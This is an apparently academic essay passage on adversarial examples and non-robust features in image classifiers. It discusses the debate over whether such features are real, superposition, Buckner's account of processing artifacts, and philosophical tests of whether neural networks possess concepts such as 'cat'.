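StylEx could find only attributes that people can see. A classifier may also respond to patterns that mean nothing to us. The best-known sign of this is adversarial examples, in which faint pixel changes change the classifier's label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many of the patterns behind these examples are real regularities in photographs, which help networks classify new pictures correctly. Many researchers had instead taken the examples as a sign that networks had fitted random noise in their training pictures, which would make the patterns worthless for new photographs.

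### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number. The label y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, which means that f(x) tends to be higher for cats than for dogs. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each picture that a small, fixed limit allows.

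Suppose the allowed change can lower the product by 0.5.

| Feature | Average product | After the worst allowed change | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Faint pixel pattern | 0.3 | −0.2 | No |

Both features help with ordinary photographs. After the attack, the ears still favour the right label, but the pattern favours the wrong one.

A tiny change can have such a large effect because it is spread over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. Suppose a feature is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by +0.02 or −0.02. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.008, about two of the 255 steps of brightness, and chooses the direction of each shift so that their effects add up, the feature changes by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.008, or about 0.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically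 change it by only 0.009.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes an attacker may make to the image, and the definition doesn't refer to what people can see. Researchers usually allow only changes too small for people to notice, but the claim that people can't see non-robust features needs its own evidence.

### Why an accurate classifier would use a fragile pattern

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case in which the measurements of each category follow a bell curve. Here is a version with two independent measurements. Shortness of muzzle averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pattern is ten times weaker but also ten times less variable, so the two are equally informative. The most accurate rule divides each average by the variance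 to get its weight:

score = 1 × muzzle + 10 × pattern

A positive score means "cat". The table shows how often three rules are right, before and after an attacker shifts the measurements by a total distance of 0.2.

| The rule uses | Ordinary pictures | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle only | 84% | 79% |
| Pattern only | 84% | 16% |
| Both | 92% | 50% |

Ignoring the pattern lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by eight percentage points, so training that rewards only accuracy will favour using it. The rule that uses both the muzzle and the pattern does not misrepresent the data, but it is fragile because a shift that is tiny compared with the differences between muzzles is large compared with the differences between patterns.

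### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues tried to teach a network nothing else:

1. Train a network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.
2. Take each training photograph and choose a new target label for it, for example "deer" for a cat.
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network answers "deer".
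4. Save the picture with the label "deer". To a person, it is a cat with the wrong label.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target label at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. In a harder version, they used a fixed rule, such as always giving cats the target label "deer". A network that learned from the visible animals would call ordinary cats deer and do worse than guessing. The tests used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad categories.

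| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The second network was trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled, but it classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The faint changes must have contained something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of deer.

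The random version has a weakness because the attack can slightly strengthen visible features, for example by making a cat's outline a little more like a deer's. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this with a very simple classifier restricted to robust features. The classifier got 23.5 percent of ordinary test pictures right after training on the randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. After training on those relabelled by a fixed rule, it got only 6.81 percent right, which is below chance. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result is more reliable, so 43.7 percent is the better figure to use.

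### Did the second network copy the first?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to about 63 percent accuracy. He then kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these mistakes got 49.7 percent of the ordinary test pictures right.

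Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. The first network's mistakes are informative because they are not random. A network that labels a horse on grass a frog may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn the same association from that label. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these labeled pictures then classified 91 percent of real digits correctly.

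In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics of their original paper, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that this was distillation but denied that it was an objection. A second network can do well on ordinary photographs only if the features it learns from the first are useful for classifying them.

The reply is right that the patterns exist. But Wallace's result does rule out a more exciting reading, that networks can learn about cats from meaningless data. People gave the first network correctly labelled pictures, and the second network received some of that information indirectly.

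### Some adversarial examples teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that exploit only one network's peculiarities. The usual attack method repeatedly changes the picture in whatever direction most raises the network's score for the target label. Getting the network to label a dog as a plane this way might make the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is a real feature of plane photographs because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran's method also requires that ten other networks still classify the picture correctly, which discourages such changes.

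| | Usual attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a second network trained on the altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row shows a repeat of the fixed-rule experiment with Nakkiran's pictures. This time, the second network learned from the visible objects and learned nothing useful from the faint changes. It gave 75.9 percent of ordinary test pictures the label that the rule had assigned to their category.

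He also trained a fragile network on pictures that contained no fragile pattern. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and wrong labels on a tenth of the 10,000 training pictures. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand very large changes to the pictures. The network was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had been trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, it changed its answer for almost every test picture after changes about one percent as large as those the brightness rule would withstand. Memorising wrong labels seems to have made it fragile.

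Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) likewise separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't.

A successful attack on one network is therefore not enough to show whether the network has found a real pattern, which is another reason to try the same picture on separately trained networks.

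### Are the patterns parts of visible ones?

A useful hidden pattern could be a small piece of something visible, such as the texture of a cat's whiskers, or a regularity in the image collection unrelated to the animal's visible features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether networks learn hidden patterns that are entangled with visible ones.

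They trained networks on altered pictures with wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on pictures in which only robust features were useful. They made each one by starting from an unrelated picture and adjusting its pixels until a robust network represented it almost like the original test picture. If robust and non-robust features were independent, the networks should have done no better than chance on these pictures.

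On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random target labels got 21 to 23 percent right on the pictures built with robust networks, against 10 percent for guessing. Networks trained with fixed-rule labels got only 11 to 14 percent. The effect was clearer on the reduced ImageNet, where the fixed-rule networks got 22 to 24 percent, against 11 percent for guessing. So some of the hidden patterns seem to belong to visible parts of the animal. But the random-label CIFAR-10 networks got 46.8 percent on ordinary test pictures, about twice as much, and entanglement with visible patterns may not explain the rest of that accuracy.

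People may also perceive more of these patterns than they realise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses two experiments on this. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool networks and showed them to people very briefly. The changes affected people's answers too, and one altered cat was often mistaken for a dog. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that networks had misclassified and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people guessed the computer's label more often than chance.

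Many of Zhou and Firestone's images looked like nonsense but were plainly visible, so people's success with them doesn't show that people can see faint changes to a photograph. In a 2023 experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, people compared two subtly altered versions of a photograph for as long as they liked. They had to say, for example, which version looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

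These results blur the line between visible and invisible patterns, but they don't show that people use the patterns to recognise cats. People's slight preference in a forced choice is a far weaker effect than a network's change from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog".

### How far do the patterns carry?

If a hidden pattern tells us something about cats, we might expect it to be useful to networks that learn in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that don't use labels:

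- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture alike.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise from a picture.

The researchers built one set of pictures that kept only the robust features of a label-trained network and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with four methods, then added a simple layer that used the networks' representations to classify pictures. For each set, they divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy when trained on natural pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. If a method reached 90 percent accuracy with natural pictures, a ratio of 0.307 would mean an accuracy of about 28 percent.

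Attacks showed the same division. They carried over well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not real features.

This goes a little too far. A network can learn to fill in missing patches without preserving a faint pattern that separates cats from dogs, so its failure to use the pattern doesn't prove that the pattern is absent from photographs. But the result does undermine the argument that the patterns are real because different networks agree on them. If those networks all learned from labels, their agreement may only reflect what they have in common.

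In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features correctly classified 59 percent of tissue images, compared with 11 percent for guessing, and 82 percent of chest X-rays, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks, which rely mainly on robust features. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over categories, on the original test images and on versions with distortions such as blur, noise and compression.

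| Collection | Test images | Ordinary network | Attack-resistant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue | Distorted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans | Distorted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The networks that had learned only non-robust features scored barely above chance on distorted images from four of the five collections, though they still did well on the chest X-rays. The distortions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from other hospitals. Even so, many of these patterns seem useful only under conditions close to those in training. An answer based on such a pattern could count as knowledge only where those conditions hold.

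### Interference inside the network

Some hidden patterns might come from the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the space of the neurons' activity, and these directions overlap slightly. The overlap normally does little harm because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together with a faint change to the picture. If the change activates 50 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with "dog" by 0.1, the network's measure of "dog" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, even though nothing doglike has appeared in the picture.

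*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed in more features, but made only cautious claims about how much this explains in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studied networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Increasing superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition.

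Attack-resistant versions of ResNet18, a real image classifier, had internal activity that was easier to separate into individual features, which suggests less superposition. Researchers could not test whether reducing superposition makes such a network more resistant to attack, because nobody knows how to vary superposition directly in it. Superposition could therefore be one cause of adversarial examples among several.

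Superposition could also explain why a second network learns from altered pictures. On Gorton and Lewis's account, the faint changes contain mixtures of features that are themselves useful. The network would then suddenly answer "dog" as a by-product of how it stores features, even though it had learned real features of dogs.

### Neither signal nor noise

Buckner argues that some of the patterns people cannot see may be processing artifacts. These can be useful for prediction because they are systematic, even though they aren't properties of the thing observed. He thinks the debate has overlooked this possibility. Researchers tended to treat hidden patterns either as random noise or as real properties of the things in the pictures.

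The Doppler effect is one of his examples. Suppose a train sounds a horn with a steady pitch of 400 hertz while travelling at 34 metres per second, a tenth of the speed of sound. Someone beside the track hears about 444 hertz as it approaches and 364 hertz as it moves away. A listener who doesn't know about the effect may conclude that the horn itself changed. One who does can work out the train's speed without knowing the horn's true pitch, by dividing the difference between the two pitches by their sum:

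(444 − 364) / (444 + 364) ≈ 0.1

The other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots the new level by about 9 percent of the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't get rid of it. With 5 waves, its peak is 5 percent of a cycle from the jump, and with 125 waves it is 0.2 percent away. An engineer can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but would get the signal's level wrong by reading it from the peak.

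Whether to use an artifact therefore depends on the purpose. The overshoot in a heartbeat recording might help pick out the phases of the rhythm, but it could cause a serious error in setting a pacemaker's voltage. Buckner concludes that until people understand where hidden patterns come from, they should neither discard them nor trust them blindly.

### Emeralds and cats

Buckner connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and we expect the next one to be green. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future time t and blue afterward. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, but we don't expect emeralds to turn blue.

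It is hard to say what is wrong with "grue". We can't reject it just because its definition mentions a time. If "bleen" means blue before t and green after it, then "green" means grue before t and bleen after it, so someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same complaint about "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched in our practice.

Nakkiran points out that under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural pictures and differs from it only on pictures that nobody would normally take. We therefore could not tell from any number of ordinary photographs which of the two a network had learned, just as examining emeralds before t cannot help us decide between "green" and "grue".

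Goh described one way to construct such a feature, by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Buckner compares these mixtures to "grue", since there is always a better feature to use instead. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-rule experiment, because an attack would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

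W. V. Quine partly answered Goodman by arguing that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, because ancestors who noticed useful similarities were more likely to survive. This gives us some reason to trust categories that seem natural. Hidden patterns don't seem natural, which might seem like a reason to dismiss them.

Buckner thinks Quine's argument doesn't support that conclusion. Evolution prepared us for a limited range of tasks, and Quine himself expected mature sciences to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories worked best. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people can't detect unaided. Similarly, our inability to see a pattern in photographs of cats is weak evidence that the pattern has nothing to do with cats.

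### Can an artifact be evidence about a cat?

If an artifact can provide evidence once people understand it, then a classifier's reliance on artifacts doesn't show that it lacks knowledge. Two invented cases help test this.

In the first, a camera produces a faint ripple in the image when the spacing of hairs in an animal's coat is close to the spacing of the sensor's pixels. Suppose cats' fine hairs often cause it and dogs' coarser hairs don't. The ripple is an artifact because the cat has no ripple on it. But the cat's fur helps cause it, and a dog in the same place would not have produced it. A classifier that answers "cat" because of the ripple can tell the cat from the dog, so it passes Goldman's test for knowledge in a setting where dogs are the only alternative.

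In the second case, an animal shelter photographs its cats with one camera and its dogs with another, and the cats' camera leaves a faint grid in every picture. Both the grid and the ripple are invisible artifacts that predict the label. But a photo of a dog taken with the cats' camera would also have the grid, and the classifier would label it a cat, so the grid is no better evidence of a cat than a sofa is.

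These cases support Buckner's view that artifacts and knowledge don't exclude each other, but they also show that understanding an artifact doesn't always make it good evidence. An engineer who understood the grid completely would tell the shelter to ignore it. Whether the animal helps produce the pattern matters more than whether people understand it.

The classifier also doesn't seem to need the understanding that Buckner asks for. On a reliabilist account, it can respond to the ripple without any theory of cameras, just as people recognised voices before anyone had a theory of sound. Its users do need some understanding, because otherwise they won't know that shrinking the photographs might remove the ripple and make the classifier's answers unreliable.

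An attacker could add the same ripple to a picture of a dog, but that counts against treating an answer based on the ripple as knowledge only if such an attack is a relevant alternative. Where nobody tampers with photographs, the possibility needn't count, just as the possibility of papier-mâché barns doesn't count against someone who identifies a barn in an ordinary district. On a website where people try to fool the classifier, it would count.

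Buckner proposes two kinds of test for artifacts. One is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern. Li and colleagues did something close to this, and their results count against many hidden patterns. The other is to intervene on the pattern and see whether the thing it predicts changes. Buckner once cycled regularly through a forest where flickering sunlight brought on a visual disturbance like those that accompany migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

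To find out whether the hidden pattern is evidence about cats, someone would have to photograph the same cats and dogs with both of the shelter's cameras, since changing the pixels shows only what the classifier responds to. The pattern would be evidence about cats if it appeared in both cameras' photographs of the cats but not of the dogs. If it appeared in all the photographs from one camera, whichever animal they showed, the classifier would have learned to recognise the camera.

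## Does a classifier have the concept of a cat?

Even a classifier that passed every test so far would use the category "cat" only to label pictures. People also use the category to think. A woman who is told that there is a cat in her shed can, without seeing it, infer that it is an animal and will need water, and wonder how it got in. Philosophers would say that she has the concept of a cat. Having a concept means being able to sort things into a category and to use that category in further thought, but accounts differ on how much further thought is required.

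### Parrots and thermometers

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom set a high standard for having a concept. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as a person might. He denies that the parrot has the concept of red, just as a thermometer that responds reliably to temperature has no concept of temperature, because neither grasps what follows from its response. A person who calls a ball red is committed to saying that it is coloured and not green, and can support the claim by saying that the ball is scarlet. For Brandom, connections like these make up the content of "red", so nobody could have that concept and no others. On this view, a classifier could be reliable enough to satisfy any reliabilist and still lack the concept of a cat.

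A two-label classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" always add up to 1 because of the formula that produces them, not because the network has learned that a cat can't be a dog. If engineers trained the same network with the labels "cat" and "animal", the formula would make "animal" less probable whenever "cat" became more probable, although every cat is an animal.

*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) uses a less demanding account, on which a network has part of a concept's meaning if it represents some of these connections, for example that cats are animals and usually have fur and four legs. Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn such connections without labels for them. One network that sorted photographs of places apparently developed a detector for airplanes, which helped it to recognise hangars and airfields. That connection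 is more than the parrot has, but such a network can use it only to get from a plane to the name of a place, not from "hangar" to a plane.

Brandom ties concepts to the practice of giving and asking for reasons, so by his standard creatures without language have no concepts. A one-year-old who recognises the family cat fails his test, as the classifier does. To find out what the classifier lacks that a baby or a parrot might have, we need a test that some creatures without language could pass.

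### Recombining ideas

In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) argued that what philosophers and psychologists call "concepts" share a kind of systematicity: a thinker can recombine the same representations in different ways. One of her examples, which Boge (2024) retells in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is an imaginary dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The easiest explanation is that the first dog represents each of the others separately from the roles of partner and threat, and can combine an individual with a role.

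Camp also requires independence from the stimulus, meaning that a creature can think about something it isn't perceiving. Many animals can represent a place they cannot see and travel there by a new route. A creature that could think of food only while looking at it would not meet this condition.

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels based their account, published in 2007, on Alex, a parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg. Alex could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or the same shape, even when the objects were new to him. Newen and Bartels concluded that a creature with the concept of red must be able to do four things:

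1. It represents red in a stable way across many different objects.
2. It also represents other properties of the same object, such as its shape.
3. It can pick out the colour even when nothing about the object makes the colour stand out.
4. It places red among the other colours, and not among shapes or warning signs.

They call the resulting system a minimal semantic net. The smallest one for red contains another colour, such as green, and two contrasting properties of a different kind, such as round and square. Red combines with round or with square, but not with green.

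A minimal net for "cat" might contain "dog", "sitting" and "standing". A two-label classifier has outputs only for "cat" and "dog". It may respond internally to ears and open mouths, as in the StylEx experiment, but these responses only raise or lower its score for "cat". Alex could report either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on the question. The classifier can only label each picture "cat" or "dog", so it cannot report that the cat's mouth is open.

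A model that handles both pictures and language does much better. The table compares the two.

| Requirement | Two-label classifier | Model that answers questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Treats many different cats alike | Yes, in familiar kinds of picture | Yes |
| Combines "cat" with other categories | No | Yes, for example "a cat asleep under a car" |
| Reports different properties of the same animal | No | Yes, though some answers may rely on shortcuts |
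| Uses the category when no cat is in view | No | Yes, in answers to written questions |
| Draws conclusions from "cat" | No | Yes, at least in words |

The second column describes what such a model can output, but that isn't conclusive evidence of how the model produces it. A model might have learned from text alone that cats need water, and learned separately to label photographs of cats. To test whether the knowledge and the labelling are connected, someone could show the model photographs of an invented animal with an invented name, tell it in writing that this animal is afraid of water, and then ask about a new photograph of the animal beside a pond. To answer correctly, the model would have to recognise the animal and apply a fact it had been given only in writing.

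It is also debatable whether a language model is independent of the stimulus, since it usually produces nothing until someone writes to it. The stimulus in Camp's condition is the thing represented, and a written question about cats is not a cat, so the model seems to meet the condition. Shea (2022) emphasises a more demanding use of concepts, in which someone works out what to do or what is true without a current stimulus to prompt her. A model that brings up cats halfway through a long chain of reasoning about mice comes close to this, although a person's question started the chain.

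Quilty-Dunn rejects the condition. He holds that concepts are a certain kind of representation and in principle require no particular ability, so a creature could have a concept that it was only ever able to use on things in front of it. On this view, the classifier's inability to represent absent cats would not settle whether it has the concept, and we would have to examine its internal states instead. Quilty-Dunn argues that human perception already represents objects in a sentence-like form that attributes a property to a thing. The classifier's score for "cat" is a single number, with no separate parts for the thing and the property, so it probably would not qualify as a concept on this view either.

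### What makes "cat" mean cat?

If a classifier labeled a fur cushion "cat", we would call this a mistake. But someone could say that the output means "cat or catlike texture", in which case the classifier was right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the alternative meaning. If nothing rules out that meaning, the classifier has no concept of a cat to misapply.

Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning in terms of information. According to his *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that a cat is present only if the probability of a cat, given the signal, is 1. This makes mistakes hard to explain, because an output "cat" that sometimes occurs without a cat does not carry the information that there is one. Dretske responded by separating learning from later use. While a teacher is correcting the learner, the signal comes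 to carry the information that there is a cat, and this fixes its meaning. Afterwards, a cushion can trigger the signal by mistake.

Jerry Fodor objected that the learner would also have responded to a cushion if the teacher had happened to show one during the lessons, so the signal already indicated cats or cushions. The objection is particularly strong for image classifiers because nearly every training photograph of a cat also shows catlike fur. The labels therefore fit "cat" and "catlike texture" almost equally well.

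Fodor proposed that mistaken uses depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. Cushions trigger "cat" only because cats do, whereas cats would still trigger it if cushions did not. A hypothetical classifier that relies only on the texture of fur fails this test. If engineers remove its response to the cushion's fur, it also stops recognising cats, so its correct answers depend on whatever caused the mistake. On Fodor's theory, its output does not mean "cat". If a second classifier also uses the shape of the body and still recognises cats after the same change, the theory gives more reason to say that its output means "cat".

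This means experiments can partly answer the question. But engineers could remove the response to cushions in many ways, and some would harm cat recognition more than others. Fodor's theory needs a principled way to choose among them.

Dretske later argued that a state's meaning depends on its function, or what it is supposed to indicate. People labelled the training pictures according to whether they showed cats, and training kept the parameters whose outputs matched those labels. On this view, the classifier's output is supposed to indicate cats, and its response to the cushion is a mistake. But a thermometer is supposed to indicate temperature in the same sense, and it has no concept of temperature. An output can have a definite meaning for its users even if the device that produces it has no concepts.

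Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two senses of "representation". A pattern of activity in a network is a representation in the functional sense if it affects what the network does, and in the relational sense only if it stands for some aspect of the world. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things, because people interpret them that way, but he finds no general justification for assuming that each unit in between does too. A unit that raises the score for "cat" is a representation in the functional sense, but it might not correspond to ears, fur or anything else we could name.

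### Abstraction, categories or proxies?

Philosophers disagree about how much credit neural networks deserve. In 2018, Cameron Buckner argued that convolutional networks perform a kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers had described but could not explain. John Locke thought that people form a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles, which seems impossible because a picture of a triangle must have a particular shape. Buckner pointed out that a network need not store such a picture. Its layers repeatedly transform the input so that differences in position, angle and lighting matter less, until very different pictures of the same kind of thing produce similar activity. A general idea of a cat could then be a region in the space of possible activity rather than an image of an average cat.

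López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, emphasises categories that nobody taught the network. The training pictures had labels such as "bedroom" or "park", but individual units came to respond to beds, cars and trees. He concludes that such categories are naturally present in collections of images, and that a network can acquire them without language. He leaves open whether they meet objective standards of correctness, so he does not claim that they are concepts in a demanding sense.

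His evidence supports the claim that networks can form categories without labels for them, but gives less support to the claim that those categories are independent of people. People took the photographs, usually with some object in the middle, and chose to divide places into bedrooms and parks. Räz adds that the usual method for finding these categories compares each unit with a fixed list of human ones. If a unit responds to something that isn't on the list, the method can only return the nearest match or nothing.

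Boge thinks that networks develop substitutes for concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies, but do not yet have concepts themselves. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not in others. For example, something inside a classifier might do what the concept of a cat does for a person sorting photographs, but be useless for working out whether a cat could fit through a fence.

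Proxies are fairly common under this definition. An automatic door presumably has one for a person. Engineers built that proxy in, but neural networks can develop their own.

Boge's main evidence that they are only proxies comes from a network that generated pictures of bedrooms. David Bau and colleagues found that some of its units produced beds and others produced smudges of greyish violet, and they improved the pictures by switching off the smudge units. Boge argues that a person would never learn that smudges belong in bedrooms. If the network connects beds with smudges the same way it connects beds with windows, it has probably learned correlations between patches of pixels, not what a bed is.

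This argument is inconclusive. Human vision also has faults that produce meaningless patches, such as the spots people see after a camera flash, and these don't show that people lack the concept of a bed. But a person can tell that the spots aren't part of the room, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the network could make the same distinction. Boge's other argument is stronger. People can add new connections to a concept throughout life, as a biology student does when learning more about genes, but a network trained for a single objective has no comparable way to enrich what it has learned.

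Another difficulty with the definition is that everyone's concepts fail in some tasks. Most people who have the concept of a cat couldn't say whether a given skeleton belonged to a cat or a small dog, and we wouldn't call their concept a proxy for a zoologist's. So failing in some tasks cannot be enough to make something a mere proxy. The failure has to show that it lacks connections that any concept of that thing would need, and Brandom, Camp, and Newen and Bartels disagree about which connections those are.

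Boge expected that attributing concepts to networks would become much more defensible once they worked with several kinds of input. Many models now do, so his conclusion fits an ordinary cat and dog classifier better than it fits those models.

### A Hans who could really do sums

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioners. Boge calls the opposite situation the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network might succeed because it has found a real and reliable pattern for which people have no concept. It would be right for good reasons that nobody could understand. If the network had only a proxy for the missing concept, it could not explain the pattern to anyone.

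His examples come from physics. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated particle collisions, using basic measurements such as particles' momentum. They then weighted the data to remove all information about the mass of a decayed particle, which physicists have to calculate from the basic measurements. In one version, the network then did no better than guessing. It had evidently relied on information about mass, although mass was not one of its inputs.

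In another, a network called SciNet predicted the position of a swinging pendulum. Its narrowest layer had three units. The activity of one matched the pendulum's damping constant, that of another matched its spring constant, and the third was hardly active. The researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to compare the units with. They would have had nothing to plot a unit's activity against if it tracked a quantity that no physicist had thought of.

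A cat classifier might likewise respond to a relation between the spacing of the eyes and the curve of the skull that separates cats from dogs but that no zoologist has described. StylEx would show a slight change in the face, and viewers might describe the face as "rounder" or not notice the change.

### Two tests for a concept inside a network

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, complains that researchers often claim to have found concepts inside networks without saying what would count against the claim. He proposes that a part of a model represents a concept only if it passes two tests:

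- The part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Removing or altering the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

A unit that is active for every picture of a cat passes the first test, but it fails the second if the network recognises cats just as well without it.

Bau and colleagues applied a version of the first test in 2017 with a method called network dissection. They used pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the method marks the regions of the pictures where the unit is most active, and compares them with the regions that people outlined for a given concept. The score is the area that both regions cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

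score = overlap / (unit's region + outlined region − overlap)

A score of 1 means the regions are identical. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04. If each region contains 100 pixels, they need to share only eight to pass this threshold, because 8/(100 + 100 − 8) is about 0.042.

Freiesleben finds these results unimpressive. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues showed scored only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most interpretable units, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Many concepts matched several units, with up to 37 for "airplane".

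This is partly an effect of the method, which counts a unit as active only at about the strongest half percent of its responses. If cats' heads covered 5 percent of the total area of the pictures, even a unit whose strongest responses all fell on cats' heads could score no more than 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a unit responds to other things, or show that it detects all cats' heads.

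The second test gives clearer results. In a follow-up study, removing single units reduced a network's accuracy on the classes they mattered for by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Freiesleben concludes that networks may well learn human concepts but do not store them in single units. He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos. Penalizing networks during training for having units that respond to only one class sometimes improved accuracy, and rewarding them for it reduced accuracy.

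A concept could still be stored in a group of units. Freiesleben's definition allows this, since a "part" of a model can be any combination of its elements. The picture generator provides some evidence, since according to López-Rubio, about 20 of the 512 units in one layer were responsible for curtains in its pictures of conference rooms. As the researchers switched these units off one at a time, fewer and fewer curtains appeared, while other objects remained as common as before. Switching units on could add an object, but this usually did not put a door in the sky or on a tree.

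The group of curtain units passes both tests, and its effects depend on the surroundings in a sensible way. But a generator has to produce a curtain that looks right in the room, while a classifier only has to produce a label. For this reason, Freiesleben expects generators to represent concepts better than classifiers do. The experiment therefore shows that units in a neural network can pass both tests, but not that those in a cat and dog classifier do.

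### Directions instead of units

If a concept is spread over many units, it might correspond to a direction in the space of their activity. Been Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to look for such directions. To find one for "whiskers", a researcher does the following:

1. Collect pictures with whiskers and pictures without them.
2. Run the network on all of them and record the activity in one layer.
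3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups.
4. Take the direction that crosses this boundary at a right angle. This is the concept activation vector.
5. For many pictures of cats, move the activity slightly in this direction and check whether the score for "cat" rises.

If it rises for 90 of 100 cats, the network's answer depends on whatever the direction represents. Steps 3 and 5 correspond roughly to Freiesleben's two tests.

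The first test can be too easy to pass this way, because in a layer with 2,048 units a flat boundary can separate almost any 100 pictures from any other 100, even if the groups are random. As with the networks that learned random labels, only new pictures can show whether the boundary holds beyond the pictures used to find it. The second test covers only small movements in a straight line, so it may miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

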